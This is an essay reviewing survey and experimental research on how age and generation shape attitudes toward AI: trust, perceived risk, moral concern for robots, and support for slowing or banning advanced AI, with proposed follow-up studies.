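Younger people can trust AI more than older people do and still see more danger in it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses the 2023 AIMS supplement. The table shows how much support for two policies rose, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation increase in age.

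| Factors held constant | Slowing down AI development | Banning some advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, income, education, politics, ethnicity and exposure to AI | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| The same, plus trust | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, plus trust and perceived risk | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The age difference nearly vanished when the researchers compared people with equal trust in AI, its makers and the government. This is what one would expect if older people favour restrictions mainly because they trust AI less. But it returned when the comparison also held perceived risk constant. In a regression of this kind, adding perceived risk can change the age figure only if risk and age are related. Each standard deviation of perceived risk raised support for a slowdown by 0.49, so the implied relation between age and perceived risk is:

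(0.03 − 0.09) / 0.49 ≈ −0.12

The figures for bans give the same answer:

(0.01 − 0.08) / 0.59 ≈ −0.12

Among people who trusted AI equally and were otherwise similar, younger adults saw slightly more risk. Younger adults as a whole probably trusted AI more, which would explain why they were still less inclined to restrict it.

The 2024 AIMS wave points in the same direction. The Prolific users were slightly younger than the national sample, and Pauketat and colleagues estimated how this age gap affected the differences between the two groups' answers. The signs of their estimates imply that younger people saw more mind in AI, showed more moral concern for it and felt more threatened by it, but were slightly less in favour of bans. Because the two samples were so close in age, the estimates are weak evidence of how large these differences are or whether each is statistically reliable. They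 do suggest that sympathy for machines and fear of them can both be stronger in younger people. In the Corion experiments, describing an assistant as autonomous also increased both.

Another AIMS result seems to contradict this. In the 2021 and 2023 waves, older people were slightly more likely to predict that AI welfare would be an important social issue in a world with widespread sentient AI, and more likely to expect that AI would need advocates for its rights. However, Pauketat and colleagues held perceived mind constant, so they compared older and younger people who saw the same amount of mind in AI. If younger people generally see more, they could care more on average and still care less than older people who see the same amount. People can also predict that an issue will be important without caring about it themselves.

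The same analysis included age and survey year but not birth year. Any difference between generations would therefore appear as an effect of age.

### Young people who use AI and worry about it

Other evidence suggests that young people worry about AI despite their familiarity with it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 61 percent of US adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42 percent of those aged 65 or over. Younger adults were also more likely to expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

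Some young users have similar reservations. Graduate students in Pal's study relied on AI without trusting it much, and computer science students in Pochampally's study objected when an agent sent an email they hadn't seen. But neither study included older people, so the findings don't show that these attitudes are typical of a generation.

People who use AI every day have more chances to notice its mistakes and to wonder what it is doing to their skills. Young people may also have more at stake, since they will spend more of their careers competing with it. This second reason depends partly on age, so it should weaken as they approach retirement.

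### Children and a robot in a closet

Children respond to robots with more sympathy than adults usually show. "Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now" (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) studied 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. The experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in a guessing game and put the robot in a closet, despite its objections. Each child then had a 50-minute interview.

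Most of the children thought that Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. They also thought it deserved fair treatment and should not suffer psychological harm. But they did not think it was entitled to freedom or civil rights. They thought that people could buy and sell it, and that it was not entitled to vote or be paid for its work. Like the American adults, who support respect for sentient AI much more often than legal rights for it, the children supported only some kinds of moral standing.

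More than half of the 15-year-olds saw Robovie as having a mind and some moral standing, but they were less likely to do so than the younger children. Later studies found similar declines with age. In *The minds of machines* (2023), Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about the voice assistant Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot Nao. The older the children were, the less they attributed human-like qualities to these machines. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025) found that younger children were more willing than older children and adults to attribute experiences such as hunger to robots. Ratings of the robots' moral standing fell along with the mental life people saw in them, as Gray, Gray and Wegner's account predicts.

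Each of these studies tested people of different ages at about the same time, so here too a difference between ages could be a difference between generations. But the 9-year-olds in Kahn's study were born only about six years after the less sympathetic 15-year-olds, so a generational explanation would require sympathy to have risen steeply in that time. It would also require the rise to have continued, because Flanagan's children were born about a decade later still, and the youngest were again the most generous to machines.

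Ageing explains the pattern more simply, because children learn what makes something alive and how machines work as they grow up. Younger children may also agree more readily when an adult asks whether a robot has feelings, which would exaggerate the decline. In either case, a sympathetic 9-year-old is likely to become more sceptical by 15, so the sympathy of young children is poor evidence that the next generation of adults will want rights for robots.

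### Does growing up with AI make people accept it?

People who have more contact with machines often like them more. In the 2014 Eurobarometer, 82 percent of Europeans who used robots had a positive view of them. In the AIMS supplement, people with more exposure to AI trusted it more (a correlation of 0.49) and were less in favour of slowing its development, though no less in favour of bans. But people who already like machines are more likely to buy and read about them, so these correlations don't show that exposure changes attitudes.

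The kind of exposure also seems to matter. In the 2021 *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) found that owning a robot or AI device did not predict moral consideration for AI, but exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five of their six measures of it. Growing up with a robot vacuum cleaner might therefore affect a child's views less than watching many films about suffering robots.

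Changes over time suggest that familiarity does not simply lead to acceptance. Robots became more common in Europe between 2012 and 2017, while general opinion of them worsened. Americans talked to AI more in 2024 than in 2021 but also felt more threatened by it. Gnambs and Appel suggest that people mostly see a technology's benefits while it is remote and give more weight to its drawbacks as it comes closer. However, these changes were among people who were mostly adults already, so they do not rule out a different effect on people who meet AI in childhood.

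No survey of adults can yet test that effect properly for chatbots. The youngest people in the 2024 AIMS wave were 18, so they were about 16 when ChatGPT came out. Children who were six when it came out will not turn 18 until around 2034. Today's young adults grew up with smartphones and voice assistants, which is different from doing homework with a program that can hold a conversation.

In the meantime, researchers could repeat Kahn's experiment with today's 9-, 12- and 15-year-olds, using the same Robovie and the same script. If today's 15-year-olds cared more about the robot than those in the original study did, age could not explain the difference. The cause might still be a change that affected everyone, so a new series of experiments should include adults from the start. If adults and teenagers changed by the same amount between rounds, the teenagers' upbringing would not be needed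 to explain the change.

Measuring exposure to AI directly would give stronger evidence than using birth year as a substitute for it. For example, a school district that can afford AI tutors for only half of its primary schools could choose those schools by lottery. The children in both groups would have the same ages and birth years and live through the same events, so researchers would not have to separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year. They could follow both groups into adulthood and test them with questionnaires, paid choices about delegation and experiments like Kahn's. They would also need to check whether any difference lasts once the children without tutors have used AI for just as long. If it disappears, the attitudes come from experience with AI at any age, and older people could acquire them by using it.
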